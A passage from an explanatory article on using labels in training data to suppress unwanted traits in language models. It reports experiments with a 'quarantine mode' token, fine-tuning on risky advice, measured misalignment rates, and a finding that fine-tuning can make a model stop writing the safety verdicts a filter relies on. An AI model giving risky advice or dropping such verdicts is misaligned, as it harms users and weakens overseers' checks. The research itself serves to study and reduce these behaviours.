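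Africa and Holmes also tested a method that sends what a model learns from bad examples into separate parameters and then deletes those parameters. It usually left less of the unwanted trait, but it could also remove wanted behaviour. After deletion, Google's Gemma model kept the historical background in 13 per cent of its answers on sports advice, compared with 89 per cent when the trait was only hidden.

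### Labels that carry over into post-training

Minder and colleagues' persona binding suggests that a label from pretraining has more effect if post-training uses the same format. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried this with a label for bad behaviour. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly in a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token, and behave well the rest of the time. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt stating that the model was in quarantine mode.

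Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for a model trained without the special documents. On broader tests, misalignment fell from 41 to 17 per cent. The same system prompt gave no protection without the documents, so the label's meaning came from midtraining. But ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no midtraining, reduced risky advice further and preserved harmless traits better. The results didn't hold reliably in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts resembling the quarantine prompt brought back some of the misbehaviour.

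Riché and Warncke report that even when a model is fine-tuned with many different system prompts, its behaviour can still depend on the special tokens around them, and can appear less when there is no system prompt.

### Why a label at the end is different

With a suffix label, the model learns to predict every word of the text without seeing the label, and it also writes without one. Training and use therefore match, so the model doesn't need dropout, a cooldown or a fixed prefix. For the same reason, a suffix can't keep a trait from carrying over to unlabelled text. In the fine-tuning example with rude answers, "Unsafe: rude." at the end comes too late to raise p, so the push towards rudeness in ordinary conversations still starts at 0.98.

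A system that relies on the verdict to stop bad answers works only if the model keeps writing the verdict, and Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make it stop. A comment in the middle of a document is also a prefix for the text after it, so that text can come to depend on the comment unless the developer blocks attention to it, as Minder and colleagues did.
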